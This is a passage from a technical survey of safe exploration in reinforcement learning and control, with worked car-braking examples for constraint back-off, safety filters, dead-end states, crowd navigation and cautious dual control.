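Raising the back-off from 0.04 to 0.085 reduces speed by about 1 m/s and makes a violation about 2,000 times less likely. The last row assumes that very rare errors follow the normal distribution, which is hard to check with a limited number of brake tests.

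How does the loss depend on the size of the error? Let r(x) be the reward for action x, and let x* be the best safe action. For an action a small distance ε below x*,

r(x* − ε) ≈ r(x*) − r′(x*)·ε + ½·r″(x*)·ε²

where r′ is the slope of the reward and r″ its curvature. At a smooth peak the slope is zero, so the loss is about ½·|r″|·ε². At a binding limit, the reward is typically still rising, so r′ is positive and the loss is about r′·ε. In the fuel example, cutting the error from 2 m/s to 0.2 m/s cuts the loss from 0.07 to 0.0007 points per second. In the stopping example, cutting the back-off by the same amount only cuts the loss from 2 to 0.2 metres per second.

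The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses this expansion to find the cost of certainty equivalence. The argument works whenever the cost function is twice differentiable. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) prove the quadratic result for the standard problem of keeping a linear system near a target at low cost. The extra cost of certainty equivalence is of order ε², while the known bound for an earlier controller that allowed for model errors was of order ε.

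The better result for the certainty-equivalent controller holds only when estimation errors are small, even though this problem has no safety constraint. Mania and colleagues point out that this controller needs a much more accurate estimate than the cautious one does before theory guarantees that it keeps the system stable. With moderate errors, the cautious controller is preferable.

The difference between ε and ε² adds up over time. Suppose that after t steps the error is 1/√t, which is how fast the error of an average typically shrinks. Over 10,000 steps the losses sum to

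without a binding constraint: 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000 ≈ 10

with a binding constraint: 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√10,000 ≈ 200

After a million steps, the totals are about 14 and 2,000 if the slope and the curvature factor are both one, the back-off equals the error, and the constraint binds at every step. These totals also require the agent's ordinary actions to provide enough information for the error to keep shrinking at this rate, which they often do not.

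In both cases the loss *per step* goes to zero. The back-off shrinks to 0.01 after 10,000 steps, so the constraint restricts exploitation less and less. The agent still loses more in total, because its remaining uncertainty adds to the loss at every step.

Schiffer and Janson also find a linear cost in their system. Their algorithm computes the best control for the estimated system. If that control is not safe for every system in the confidence set, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest one that is. The replacement differs from the original by order ε and adds at most about that much to the total cost.

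### When the best action has slack

If the road also has a speed limit of 25 m/s, the best safe speed is 25 m/s. The car can stop from that speed in 45.5 m, which leaves 14.5 m of slack in the stopping constraint. Choosing this speed safely requires establishing only that μ is at least 0.53, not its exact value.

| Speed limit | Stopping distance at that speed | Slack | Lowest μ at which the speed is safe |
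|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m/s | 23.6 m | 36.4 m | 0.28 |
| 25 m/s | 45.5 m | 14.5 m | 0.53 |
| 28 m/s | 57.1 m | 2.9 m | 0.67 |
| none (best safe speed 28.7 m/s) | 60 m | 0 | 0.70 |

With a limit of 18 m/s, the stopping constraint does not restrict exploitation, because the initial lower bound of 0.3 on μ already allows the car to drive at the best speed. With a limit of 25 m/s, the car needs no back-off after one successful brake test at 0.54 g. With a limit of 28 m/s, the estimate of μ must be accurate to within 0.034, rather than the 0.17 that is enough at 25 m/s. If the error shrinks as 1/√n after n measurements, this accuracy requires about 25 times as many measurements. Without a speed limit, no number of noisy measurements is enough for the car to drive at the best speed, because it always needs some allowance for error and the best speed leaves none.

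*Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) bounds the performance lost through errors in the model. One term of the bound comes from tightening the constraints. This term is zero when the errors are small enough that the best controller satisfies the tightened constraints, but if that controller operates at the limit of the original constraints, the term is nonzero however small the errors are.

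Very loose constraints have almost no effect. Hutchinson and colleagues note that if the starting information shows that every available action is safe, the agent faces an ordinary bandit problem. In a control system, random disturbances can still carry the system towards a distant limit. But according to Schiffer and Janson, if both limits are further away than about (log T)² in a run of T steps, any reasonable controller will, with high probability, never reach them.

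### An algorithm whose regret depends on slack

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, turned this distinction into bounds on regret. In their problem, the agent chooses an action x, which is a list of numbers, and then observes a noisy loss. The expected loss is θ·x, where θ is unknown. Every action must satisfy

θ·(Bx) ≤ c

where the matrix B and the positive number c are known. The agent never observes the left-hand side. It has to infer θ from the losses.

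The Safe-LUCB algorithm has two phases. For the first T′ rounds, it takes random actions from a small set that is safe for every θ consistent with the starting information. In each later round, it calculates a confidence set for θ and the set of actions known to be safe, then takes the known-safe action with the lowest optimistic loss. An action's optimistic loss is its lowest loss under any θ in the confidence set.

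Amani and colleagues split the regret of each round in the second phase into two parts:

(true loss of the chosen action − its optimistic loss) + (its optimistic loss − true loss of the best safe action)

The first part of the regret comes from the algorithm's optimistic estimates, as it does without a safety constraint, and it shrinks as data come in. The second part is the chosen action's optimistic loss minus the best action's true loss. Without a safety constraint, this is never positive, because the algorithm picks the action with the lowest optimistic loss, and the best action is available with an optimistic loss no higher than its true loss. With a constraint, the best safe action may be missing from the known-safe set, so the second part can be positive. Amani and colleagues call it the "regret of safety".

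The size of this part depends on what they call the safety gap:

Δ = c − θ·(Bx*)

This is the slack at the best safe action x*. It differs from the starting margin, which is how far the initially known safe action lies inside the constraint. In this problem, the agent can always choose x = 0, which makes the left-hand side zero, so the starting margin is c. An agent can have a large starting margin and a safety gap of zero, like the car on the road without a speed limit.

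If the slack Δ is positive and the agent knows it, the first phase takes a number of rounds proportional to (log T)/Δ², so halving Δ makes the phase four times as long. Afterwards, with high probability, the known-safe set contains the best action in every round, and the regret of safety is zero or negative. Total regret is then of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate even without a safety constraint.

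If Δ is zero, the best action lies exactly on the limit, and any allowance for uncertainty can exclude it. The agent then faces a trade-off over the length of the first phase. Each exploratory round costs about one unit of regret. After T′ such rounds the error is about 1/√T′, and the agent loses roughly that much in each remaining round. Leaving out constants, the total is

T′ + T/√T′

A shorter first phase reduces the loss during exploration but leaves a larger back-off for the rest of the run. Total regret is smallest when the length of the first phase, T′, is of order T^(2/3), and the regret is then of the same order. For 10,000 rounds, the formula gives about 290 exploratory rounds and a total regret of about 880.

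That is more than four times the 200 units in the earlier calculation, in which the agent kept learning about the limit as it exploited. Safe-LUCB may not learn about the limit while exploiting, because repeating an action x reveals θ·x, but the constraint depends on θ·(Bx), which may involve a different part of θ. The same problem arises with the car, since cruising provides no information about grip.

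In a simulation by Amani and colleagues, regret grew much faster when the first phase was left out. The agent must know Δ in advance or else explore as though it were zero. To address this, they proposed a variant that calculates a lower bound on Δ from the data and stops exploring once this bound shows that it has explored enough. In a simulation with positive slack, the variant did better than assuming Δ was zero, but they did not derive a separate regret bound for it.

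### Learning about the limit while exploiting

Later algorithms achieve regret of order √T even when the best action leaves no slack in the constraint, but they solve a different problem. In the version that Hutchinson and colleagues study, the agent receives a noisy measurement of the constrained quantity in every round, as well as the reward.

The ROFUL algorithm uses two estimates of the safe set. The optimistic set contains every action that is safe for *at least one* value in the confidence set, while the pessimistic set is the known-safe set. ROFUL finds the most promising action in the optimistic set, then moves from the safe action, here zero, as far towards it as the pessimistic set allows.

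The agent's action points in the same direction as the one it first selected, so the measurement shows how far it can go in that direction. If the agent chooses the same direction n times, the back-off shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and the losses add up to order √T, as in the sum that came to 200. The agent now gets from exploitation the information that Safe-LUCB had to gather in a separate phase.

ROFUL's bound is of order d√T, where d is the number of dimensions. According to Hutchinson and colleagues, Moradipari et al. (2021) first studied this version of the problem and obtained d^(3/2)·√T, and others, including Pacchiano and colleagues, reached d√T before ROFUL. ROFUL's advantage over these algorithms is practical, and it is greatest when the constraint is not very restrictive.

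A further result isolates the restriction on exploitation. If the best direction is clearly better than all others, the agent can identify it after a number of rounds that grows only with the square of log T. A modified version of ROFUL that does this has a bound with two terms, one for finding the direction and one of order √T. The second term no longer depends on the number of dimensions, because the agent only has to learn how far it may go along a single line. Even after identifying the best action, the agent must approach it gradually.

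*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025) obtains a similar result with less computation because it does not search for the most optimistic action. The algorithm adds random noise to its estimates, picks the action that looks best under the noisy estimates, and scales that action back towards a known safe one. Its regret is of order √(d³T), and it never violates the constraint.

*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) extends the idea to control systems with several dimensions, for which the best earlier regret bound was of order T^(2/3). Its algorithm selects an optimistic policy and blends it with a known safe policy, using as much of the optimistic one as it can show to be safe. This gives regret of order √T. Only the safe policy has to satisfy the constraint with room to spare. Unlike in earlier work, the constraint requires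 each step to be safe with at least a fixed probability, say 99%, so the risk accumulates over a run.

Amani and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can beat T^(2/3) regret when the best action has no slack and the agent never observes the constrained quantity. The later algorithms do not answer this question because they give the agent more information. A sensor that measures how close the agent is to the limit can therefore help more than a better algorithm.

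Hutchinson and colleagues also observe that work on safe optimization with Gaussian processes typically assumes that the best action satisfies the constraint with slack. These methods can handle nonlinear functions, but the assumption excludes the hardest case for exploitation.

### Methods that aim for the limit

If the best safe policy lies on the cost limit, an agent might do better by aiming for it directly. Fan and colleagues think that standard methods are too cautious because they check whether a policy is within the limit but not how much of the allowance it leaves unused. They show that when actions that raise the reward also raise the cost, an agent can gain reward by using part of a small unused allowance. To a first approximation, the gain is proportional to the amount used, just as the reward lost by backing off from the limit is proportional to the size of the back-off.

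Each update of Fan and colleagues' algorithm has two components. One improves the reward while leaving the expected cost roughly unchanged. The other moves the cost towards the limit, upwards if the policy is below it and downwards if it is above. They prove that the cost converges to the limit if the algorithm is given the exact cost and the exact gradients, which are the rates at which reward and cost change with the policy. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate all of these from samples.

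On one simulated navigation task, the algorithm earned more reward than two existing methods and kept its cost near the limit, while their costs settled well below it. This supports the claim that some methods lose reward by staying too far inside the constraint, although one task is not enough to tell how common the problem is.

The algorithm limits expected total cost, which individual runs may exceed, and in a simulator nobody is harmed while the policy is over the limit. The result therefore does not show that an agent can do without back-off when every step must be safe. On the road, a car that adjusted its stopping distance towards a 60 m limit from both sides would sometimes need more than 60 m to stop, and would do so about half the time if its errors were symmetric around the limit. ROFUL also moves towards the limit, but only from the safe side and only as far as its data allow.

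## States that are still safe but lead to a crash

Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s and is 30 m from a stationary obstacle. It has not hit anything, but at μ = 0.7 it needs 45.5 m to stop. If there is no room to steer around the obstacle, the car will hit it at 14.6 m/s even with the brakes fully on.

A rule that only forbids collisions comes too late here, because the car doesn't break it until impact. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this delay between an action and its consequences as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) gave that name to states from which the system eventually hits an obstacle whatever it does. More generally, a dead-end state is one from which every policy eventually breaks the safety constraint.

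The rule that the car must be able to stop within 60 m already keeps it out of dead-end states, at least when obstacles don't move. For most problems, nobody has such a formula, so the agent or its designer has to work out which states to avoid.

### Working backwards from the crash

*Safety with Agency* (2025) defines the maximal safe set as all states from which some policy can prevent failure indefinitely. One way to find it is to start with the failure states and work backwards.

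The road is divided into cells. At each step, the car raises or lowers its speed by one cell per step, or keeps it the same, and then moves forward at the new speed. It crashes if its new speed is greater than the number of free cells ahead.

The first round of the calculation marks every state from which all actions cause an immediate crash. A car at speed 4 can slow down only to 3, so it crashes if it has fewer than three free cells. The second round marks the states from which every action leads to a crash or to a marked state. With four free cells at speed 4, for example, braking brings the car to speed 3 with one free cell, which the first round marked. Later rounds repeat this step. The table gives the fewest free cells that remain unmarked:

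| Speed | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

A fourth round changes nothing, so the unmarked states are exactly those that the car can keep safe for ever.

When the car's braking strength is unknown, a state counts as known to be safe only if a single policy avoids a crash at every possible braking strength. Suppose braking lowers the speed by two on a good road but only by one on a bad road. If the road type is unknown, a car at speed 4 must keep six free cells ahead, although two would be enough on the good road.

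Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, write this calculation as an equation. They give every pair of a state x and an action u a score G. The score is 1 if x already breaks the constraint, and otherwise

G(x, u) = γ · max over possible next states x′ of [ min over actions u′ of G(x′, u′) ]

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The maximum stands for the worst outcome that the agent's model allows, and the minimum for the agent's best response to it. If the worst case leads to a violation after N steps, G equals γ to the power N. If the agent can always avoid a violation, G is zero. With γ = 0.9, a car that brakes at speed 4 with five free cells has a score of 0.9³, or 0.73, because it crashes three steps later.

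The calculation is easy with two quantities, speed and distance, but according to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. With 100 possible values for each, two quantities give 10,000 states and six give a trillion. LaValle's *The region of inevitable collision*, part of a textbook on motion planning, notes that the region can look quite different from the obstacles that cause it. A small aeroplane that flies into a cave of narrow corridors may be unable to avoid a crash long before it is near a wall.

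### Why both limits become tighter

When actions have delayed effects, an exploratory action has to be safe now and also leave the agent with a way to stay safe afterwards. The brake test on an empty, straight road meets this condition because it leaves the car slower than before. Testing the grip by braking as late as possible in front of a wall does not, because the car can't stop in time if the grip is poorer than expected.

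Exploitation becomes harder for the same reason. The car can still stop when it is travelling at 25 m/s and is 50 m from an obstacle. If it keeps its speed for another 0.2 seconds, it covers more distance than it would by braking and hits nothing. But it then has only 45 m left and needs 45.5 m to stop. An agent that checked only whether its next state was a collision would keep driving for well over another second.

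Delay also makes errors harder to correct. An agent that overestimates a car's grip starts braking too late and discovers its error only when the car can no longer stop in time. The same error would matter less if the agent could observe a small violation and correct it at the next step.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, introduced the requirement that an exploring agent be able to return. They observed that most exploration algorithms with strong guarantees assumed an ergodic environment, where a suitable policy can reach any state from any other, so the agent can eventually undo every mistake. But a crashed helicopter cannot take off again, and a skier who enters a valley without a lift cannot get back up.

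Their definition uses two policies. The agent explores with an outbound policy from its home state until someone recalls it at a random time T. It then switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy such that

P(the agent gets home after the recall at time T) ≥ δ

This probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the environment. Moldovan and Abbeel then look for the pair of policies that solves

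maximize the expected sum of γᵗ × (reward + exploration bonus)
subject to P(the agent gets home) ≥ δ

Here γ makes later rewards count for less. The exploration bonus is an artificial reward for actions whose results are poorly known. Many existing algorithms already used such a bonus, so the return constraint could make them safe without changing how they explored.

Moldovan and Abbeel show that simpler definitions of safety fail. One forbids a fixed list of states and actions. An action with a 1% chance of trapping the agent may be acceptable once, but an agent that takes it 500 times will almost certainly get stuck, so safety depends on the whole policy. Another definition requires only that *some* way back exists in each possible environment. If the way back is on the left in half of the environments and on the right in the other half, this requirement is met, but the agent doesn't know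 which way to go.

The third is to plan for the average environment. Suppose a gate on the way home is either permanently open or permanently locked, with equal probability. In the average environment, each attempt to pass succeeds half the time, so an agent that keeps trying is sure to get through. In reality, it has a 50% chance of never getting home.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every case quickly. The proof translates a standard logic puzzle into an exploration problem. The puzzle is to find out whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. In the exploration problem, the route home has one stage for each condition, and the agent, which doesn't know the values, can pass a stage only if its condition holds. The agent has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast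 test for whether a safe policy exists would also solve the puzzle quickly.

Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace the exact constraint with a stricter one that is easier to compute. They plan in the average environment but subtract a penalty for every uncertain move. In their grid world, a move that succeeds with probability p has a penalty of 2p(1 − p), which is zero if the outcome is certain. The algorithm first calculates the best return policy and a lower bound on the chance of getting home from each state. It then finds the best exploration policy for which this bound stays above δ. Every policy that passes is δ-safe, but the algorithm also rejects some δ-safe policies. In the grid world, the penalty was about twice as large as necessary.

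Each square of the grid had a height from 1 to 5. The agent could see the heights of neighbouring squares and drop down any cliff, but climb only one level at a time. In one grid, the algorithm avoided a move because it had not found a way back, then made the move after exploring elsewhere and finding one. Across randomly generated grids, agents with the safety constraint explored a larger share of the squares than agents without it, which tended to get stuck in pits.

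The second experiment used terrain data for an area of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km. A simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°, so it could easily enter craters that it could not leave. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell in 15,000 steps, using entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
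|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover without a safety constraint learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the constrained rovers, the one with the loosest requirement learned almost five times as much as the one with the strictest. Safety constraints therefore do limit exploration, but ignoring dead ends can limit it even more. A rover with a 98% requirement calculated for the average terrain did as badly as the one without a constraint, so the improvement came from accounting for uncertainty about the way back.

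Even the strictest level allowed a 2% chance of losing the rover. Because the algorithm treated the heights as normally distributed, it could not guarantee that any exploration was safe. That risk might be acceptable for a cheap robot, but hardly for a car with passengers.

### Fallback policies and filters

A car is usually safe if it can brake to a stop, even if it can't return to where it started, so braking can serve as its fallback policy. The car then only has to check that braking will still work after its next action, without knowing the whole maximal safe set.

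A safety filter checks each action that the learning policy proposes and overrides any after which the fallback could no longer keep the agent safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon et al., 2026) compares several versions. In the simplest, called model predictive shielding, the filter simulates the proposed policy for one short interval and the fallback after that. It accepts the action if the whole simulated path is safe and ends in a state where the agent can safely stay, such as standing still. Otherwise it applies the fallback.

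Suppose a brake test has shown the car that μ is at least 0.5. It is driving at 20 m/s, a stationary obstacle is 55 m ahead, and the filter makes a decision every half second. The learning policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². The filter then does the following:

1. It predicts the result of the proposed action. After half a second, the car will have travelled 10.25 m and reached 21 m/s.
2. It calculates the stopping distance from there with the lowest possible grip, which is 21²/(2 × 0.5 × 9.81) = 44.95 m.
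3. It adds the two distances. The total is 55.2 m, slightly more than the 55 m available.
4. It rejects the action and applies the brakes for half a second.

If the policy had proposed keeping the speed at 20 m/s, the total would have been 50.8 m and the filter would have accepted. Accelerating was also safe on the actual road, where μ is 0.7, since the car would have needed only 42.4 m. The filter rejected acceleration because the road's grip was not yet known.

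The car stays safe because the filter accepts an action only if the fallback will work afterwards. If the filter rejects the next action, the car can therefore still brake safely. This holds only if the car starts in a state from which the fallback works and the filter's model is correct about the worst case. The filter applies the same check whether the learning policy chose the action for information or for reward, so it restricts both exploration and exploitation.

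A filter that can only accept or brake makes the car jerky. Half a second later, the car is moving at 17.5 m/s with 45.6 m left. If the policy proposes to accelerate again, the filter accepts, because the car needs only 44.1 m. Wang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* describes a filter that instead picks the safe plan closest to the proposed one. At the first decision, such a filter would have allowed an acceleration of about 1.9 m/s².

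According to Kim and colleagues, these filters are also too cautious because they check whether the *fallback* is safe instead of whether the proposed policy is. Suppose the car is at 20 m/s and 45 m from the obstacle, and the policy proposes moving into an empty lane. If the car started to change lanes and braked after half a second, it would need 50.8 m to stop and would hit the obstacle, so the simplest filter rejects the plan. But the full lane change takes about 34 m at a sideways acceleration of 0.5 g, and the car could then brake safely in the other lane.

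A version called gatekeeper avoids this by also checking later times for switching to the fallback. It would accept the plan because the car can complete the lane change before switching. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the proposed action in every state where the simplest filter does, and sometimes in others. However, its predictions have to stay correct for longer, which is harder if the obstacle is another vehicle.

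### Where learning stops

Yang and colleagues study where the known-safe set stops growing. Their algorithm alternates between calculating the largest set of state-action pairs that is safe under the current model and using data from inside that set to narrow down what could happen outside it. Like SafeOpt, it needs a Lipschitz constant for the second step, in this case a bound on how fast the next state changes with the current state and action.

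Yang and colleagues prove that the safe set never shrinks and the model never becomes more uncertain. If there are finitely many states and actions, both stop changing after a finite number of rounds. At this equilibrium, the safe set is the largest the model allows, and the model is as precise as data from the safe set can make it. But the set may still be smaller than the one an agent with a perfect model could use.

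They tested this on a simulated object that moves along a line and has to stay within limits on position and speed. The agent knew the exact dynamics only near the resting point. Elsewhere, its model allowed a range of outcomes. After eight rounds without a violation, it had found the entire safe set. Small changes to the starting information had large effects, however:

| Change to the starting information | Rounds | Share of the true safe set found |
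|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 100% |
| Wider range of possible outcomes elsewhere | 11 | 100% |
| Smaller region with exact dynamics | 2 | 0.44% |
| Lipschitz constant 10% too high | 10 | 100% |
| Lipschitz constant 16% too high | 2 | 1.08% |

Greater initial uncertainty only delayed the equilibrium, but with a slightly worse Lipschitz constant or a smaller known region, the first rounds of data didn't enlarge the set enough to start the process, and the agent remained almost where it began. In a second task with a pendulum, the algorithm stopped short of the full set even with its standard settings. Yang and colleagues could not tell whether safe exploration had reached its limit or their algorithm had fallen short of it, because the algorithm uses an approximation to rule out possibilities.

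The experiments were also easier than real exploration in some ways. The environment had no random disturbances, and the agent could choose any starting state. A real car would have to drive safely to each state before testing it.

### When no action is permitted

Obstacles that move by themselves are harder to handle because a filter has to predict what they might do. If it assumes the worst, it may reject everything. Suppose the car must always be able to stop before reaching the nearest pedestrian, in case that person steps into the road. If μ is known to be at least 0.5, the car can drive at up to 14 m/s when the pedestrian is 20 m ahead, 7 m/s at 5 m, and 3.1 m/s at 1 m. On a crowded street where somebody is always right in front of it, the car may be unable to move, and then it earns no reward and learns nothing about the road.

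Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the freezing robot problem. They found that once a crowd was complex enough, existing planners classified every path forward as unsafe. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes one cause as an explosion of uncertainty. After two seconds, a person who walks at up to 1.5 m/s could be anywhere in a circle with a 3 m radius. With only one person per 10 m², scattered at random, these circles would cover about 94% of the floor.

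Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect predictions would not solve the problem. If the robot treats everyone's path as fixed, it has to find a gap between those paths, and each additional person leaves less space. When people walk towards it shoulder to shoulder, it finds no gap. But people make room for one another, and they would make room for the robot too. In one of Trautman's trials, a robot that did not account for this hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

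A robot that assumed everybody would give way would be dangerous, because it would drive at people who had not seen it. Trautman's method instead predicts the paths of the robot and the people together, and treats futures in which any two of them come very close to each other as unlikely. The robot follows its own part of the most likely joint future. If somebody doesn't make room, the robot's new observations outweigh its expectation of cooperation, and it goes around that person.

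Trautman tested this in 488 runs in a university cafeteria at busy times. With nearly one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot remotely. A planner that did not expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. This is good evidence that expecting cooperation helps in crowds, but the planner offers no guarantee in any single encounter. It also relied on overhead cameras to track people. *Frozone* (2020) points out that early solutions used fixed cameras or simulations and so avoided practical difficulties, such as losing sensor data while a robot moves.

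Later work questions how cooperative people are. *SICNav* (2023) notes that pedestrians on a packed pavement may compete for space. Its planner models each person as pursuing their own goal and responding to the robot's movements, and accounts for these responses when choosing a path. Such a model can still be wrong about a particular person. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that worst-case planning needs only correct limits on how people can move, not accurate predictions of their behaviour. However, it adds that worst-case planning is known to make robots freeze in dense crowds.

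Another approach is to give a weaker guarantee. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, safety among moving obstacles generally cannot be guaranteed forever. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) therefore guarantees only that the robot will not be at fault in a collision, provided that it senses and predicts its surroundings correctly. Each of the robot's plans includes a fail-safe manoeuvre.

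Wang and Althoff take a similar approach for cars, which they call legal safety. Their filter accounts for everything other vehicles could do within the traffic rules and the laws of physics. This can allow the car much more freedom than the most pessimistic assumption would. Suppose the car follows another vehicle, both travel at 25 m/s, and the car takes 0.3 seconds to react. The car would have to stay 53 m behind if the vehicle ahead could stop instantly, but only 7.5 m behind if that vehicle can brake no harder than the car.

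When another driver breaks a rule, the filter stops relying on that rule for that driver. If it then finds no safe plan, the car continues with the last plan that passed the check, which ends in a safe state. If necessary, the car switches to an emergency manoeuvre, but this may come too late to prevent a crash. In simulations where the car took random actions corrected by the filter, the car never caused a collision, but other vehicles hit it in 11.5% of the runs. The simulator replayed recorded traffic, so those vehicles could not react to the car as real drivers would.

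## How algorithms choose between learning, reward and caution

The limits on exploration and exploitation reinforce each other. An agent that is unsure where the safety limit lies has to keep its actions small. Small actions provide little information, so the agent stays unsure.

Suppose a car is learning how strongly it responds to steering. It has 1 m to spare on each side of its lane, after allowing for gusts of wind. Briefly steering by one degree shifts the car sideways by b metres, and at first b could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2. The car may therefore steer by at most 0.5°. Gusts typically change the measured shift by 0.2 m, so one test at 0.5° gives b with an error of about 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes 16 such tests. If b could be as large as 4, the car could steer by only 0.25° and would need 64 tests for the same accuracy.

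Progress also speeds up further learning. Once the car knows that b is at most 1, it can safely steer by 1°, and each test then provides as much information as four earlier ones. Schiffer and Janson show that in the systems they study, the corrections needed to stay safe can speed up learning from the start.

### A controller too cautious to learn

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960 and 1961 and called it dual control. He pointed out that the best controller for an uncertain system has to regulate the system while experimenting on it. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) calls the two components probing and caution. Too much probing leads to poor control, and too much caution to poor learning. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) notes that reinforcement learning researchers know the same duality as the exploration-exploitation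 trade-off.

Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, show with a very simple system how caution can stop learning altogether. The state x is the distance from a target, and the controller chooses a number u at each step:

next x = a·x + b·u + random disturbance

The controller knows a but not b. Its best estimate of b is m, with variance s². If control effort costs nothing, a certainty-equivalent controller chooses u = −a·x/m, which would bring the system exactly to the target if the estimate were right and there were no disturbance. A cautious controller minimizes the expected squared distance after the next step, which gives

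u = −a·m·x / (m² + s²)

The larger the uncertainty s², the smaller the action. But the action also determines how much the controller learns. If the disturbance has variance q, the variance of b after the step is

new s² = s²·q / (u²·s² + q)

so with u near zero, it hardly changes. Here is one step with a, x, m and q all equal to 1 and s² equal to 100:

| Controller | Action u | Expected squared distance after the step, without the disturbance | New variance of b |
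|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent | −1 | 100 | 0.99 |
| Cautious | −0.0099 | 0.99 | 99.03 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 100 |

The cautious controller makes the best choice for the next step, but if x and m stay near 1, it needs about 50 steps to halve the variance. If the variance started at 10,000, halving it would take about 5,000 steps. As the uncertainty grows, the controller comes closer to doing nothing and learning nothing. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon.

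The cautious controller fails because it plans only one step ahead. Klenske and Hennig calculated the best first action for a two-step plan and found that it was noticeably different from zero, because what the controller learns from the first action makes the second more accurate. Even for this system, the two-step calculation has no exact formula, and for most systems the optimal dual controller is practically impossible to compute. Engineers instead use approximations, such as adding a test signal to the control or setting a minimum size for the control.

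Feldbaum's controller can accept a worse result now if the information it gains will make up for it later. An agent under a safety constraint can't make that trade when the informative action might be unsafe. It can only make full use of the actions the constraint allows.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about safety

Algorithms commonly judge safety pessimistically, by the worst value in the confidence set, and reward optimistically, by the best. Among the actions that pass this safety test, the agent chooses the one that could earn the most reward, even if it has tried others more often.

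Pacchiano and colleagues use this principle in their LC-LUCB algorithm. It follows the five steps given earlier, for an agent with a limit τ on the cost of each round. An action's worst-case cost is its estimated cost + α_c·w, where w is the allowance for uncertainty about that action. The known-safe set contains the actions whose worst-case cost is at most τ. From this set, the algorithm takes the action with the highest optimistic reward, which is the estimated reward + α_r·w.

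The multipliers α_c and α_r are at least 1 and determine how wide the two confidence sets are. LC-LUCB's main innovation is to make α_r larger than α_c.

To see why this is necessary, suppose an agent has to choose between a familiar action and a promising one. It can mix either with the safe action, and τ is 0.5.

| Action | True reward | True cost | Estimated reward | Estimated cost | Allowance w |
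|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Familiar | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Promising | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The promising action is the best safe one, but unlucky data have led the agent to underestimate its reward and overestimate its cost. With both multipliers at 1, the worst-case cost is 0.65 + 0.15 = 0.8, so the agent may move only halfway from the safe action to the promising one. The optimistic reward is 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.9 for the promising action, which matches its true reward, but only 0.7 for the half-and-half mixture. The agent therefore takes the familiar action, which earns 0.8 and provides no information about the promising one. It repeats this choice in every later round, each time earning 0.1 less than the promising action would.

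Without a safety constraint, the agent would compare 0.9 with 0.8 and try the promising action. Widening both confidence sets equally doesn't help. Wider sets make the promising action look more rewarding, but they also reduce the share of it that the agent may take, and the optimistic reward of the mixture stays below 0.8 however wide the sets are.

Now suppose α_r is 4.33 and α_c is still 1. The optimistic reward of the promising action rises to 0.75 + 4.33 × 0.15 = 1.4, and that of the mixture to 0.95. No action can earn 1.4, but the agent uses the figure only to rank the actions. It now chooses the mixture. At first it earns 0.7, less than the familiar action would earn, and learns only a quarter as much per round as it would from the promising action itself. But once its estimates are right and the allowance has fallen to 0.05, it may go 86% of the way to the promising action and earns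 0.84.

### How much wider the reward set must be

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the safe action has reward r₀ and cost c₀, then 1 − r₀ is the most the agent could gain by leaving it, and τ − c₀ is the starting margin. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that optimism works if

(1 + α_c)(1 − r₀) ≤ (τ − c₀)(α_r − 1)

The proof compares a loss with a gain. If the agent may go only a fraction γ of the way to the best action, the mixture earns up to (1 − γ)(1 − r₀) less than that action. The wider reward set adds at least γ(α_r − 1)w to the mixture's optimistic reward. The estimated cost can be too high by w, and the algorithm adds another α_c·w, so in the worst case

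(1 − γ)/γ = (1 + α_c)·w / (τ − c₀)

Requiring the gain to be at least as large as the loss gives the condition above. The allowance w cancels out, so the same multipliers work in every round, however much the agent knows.

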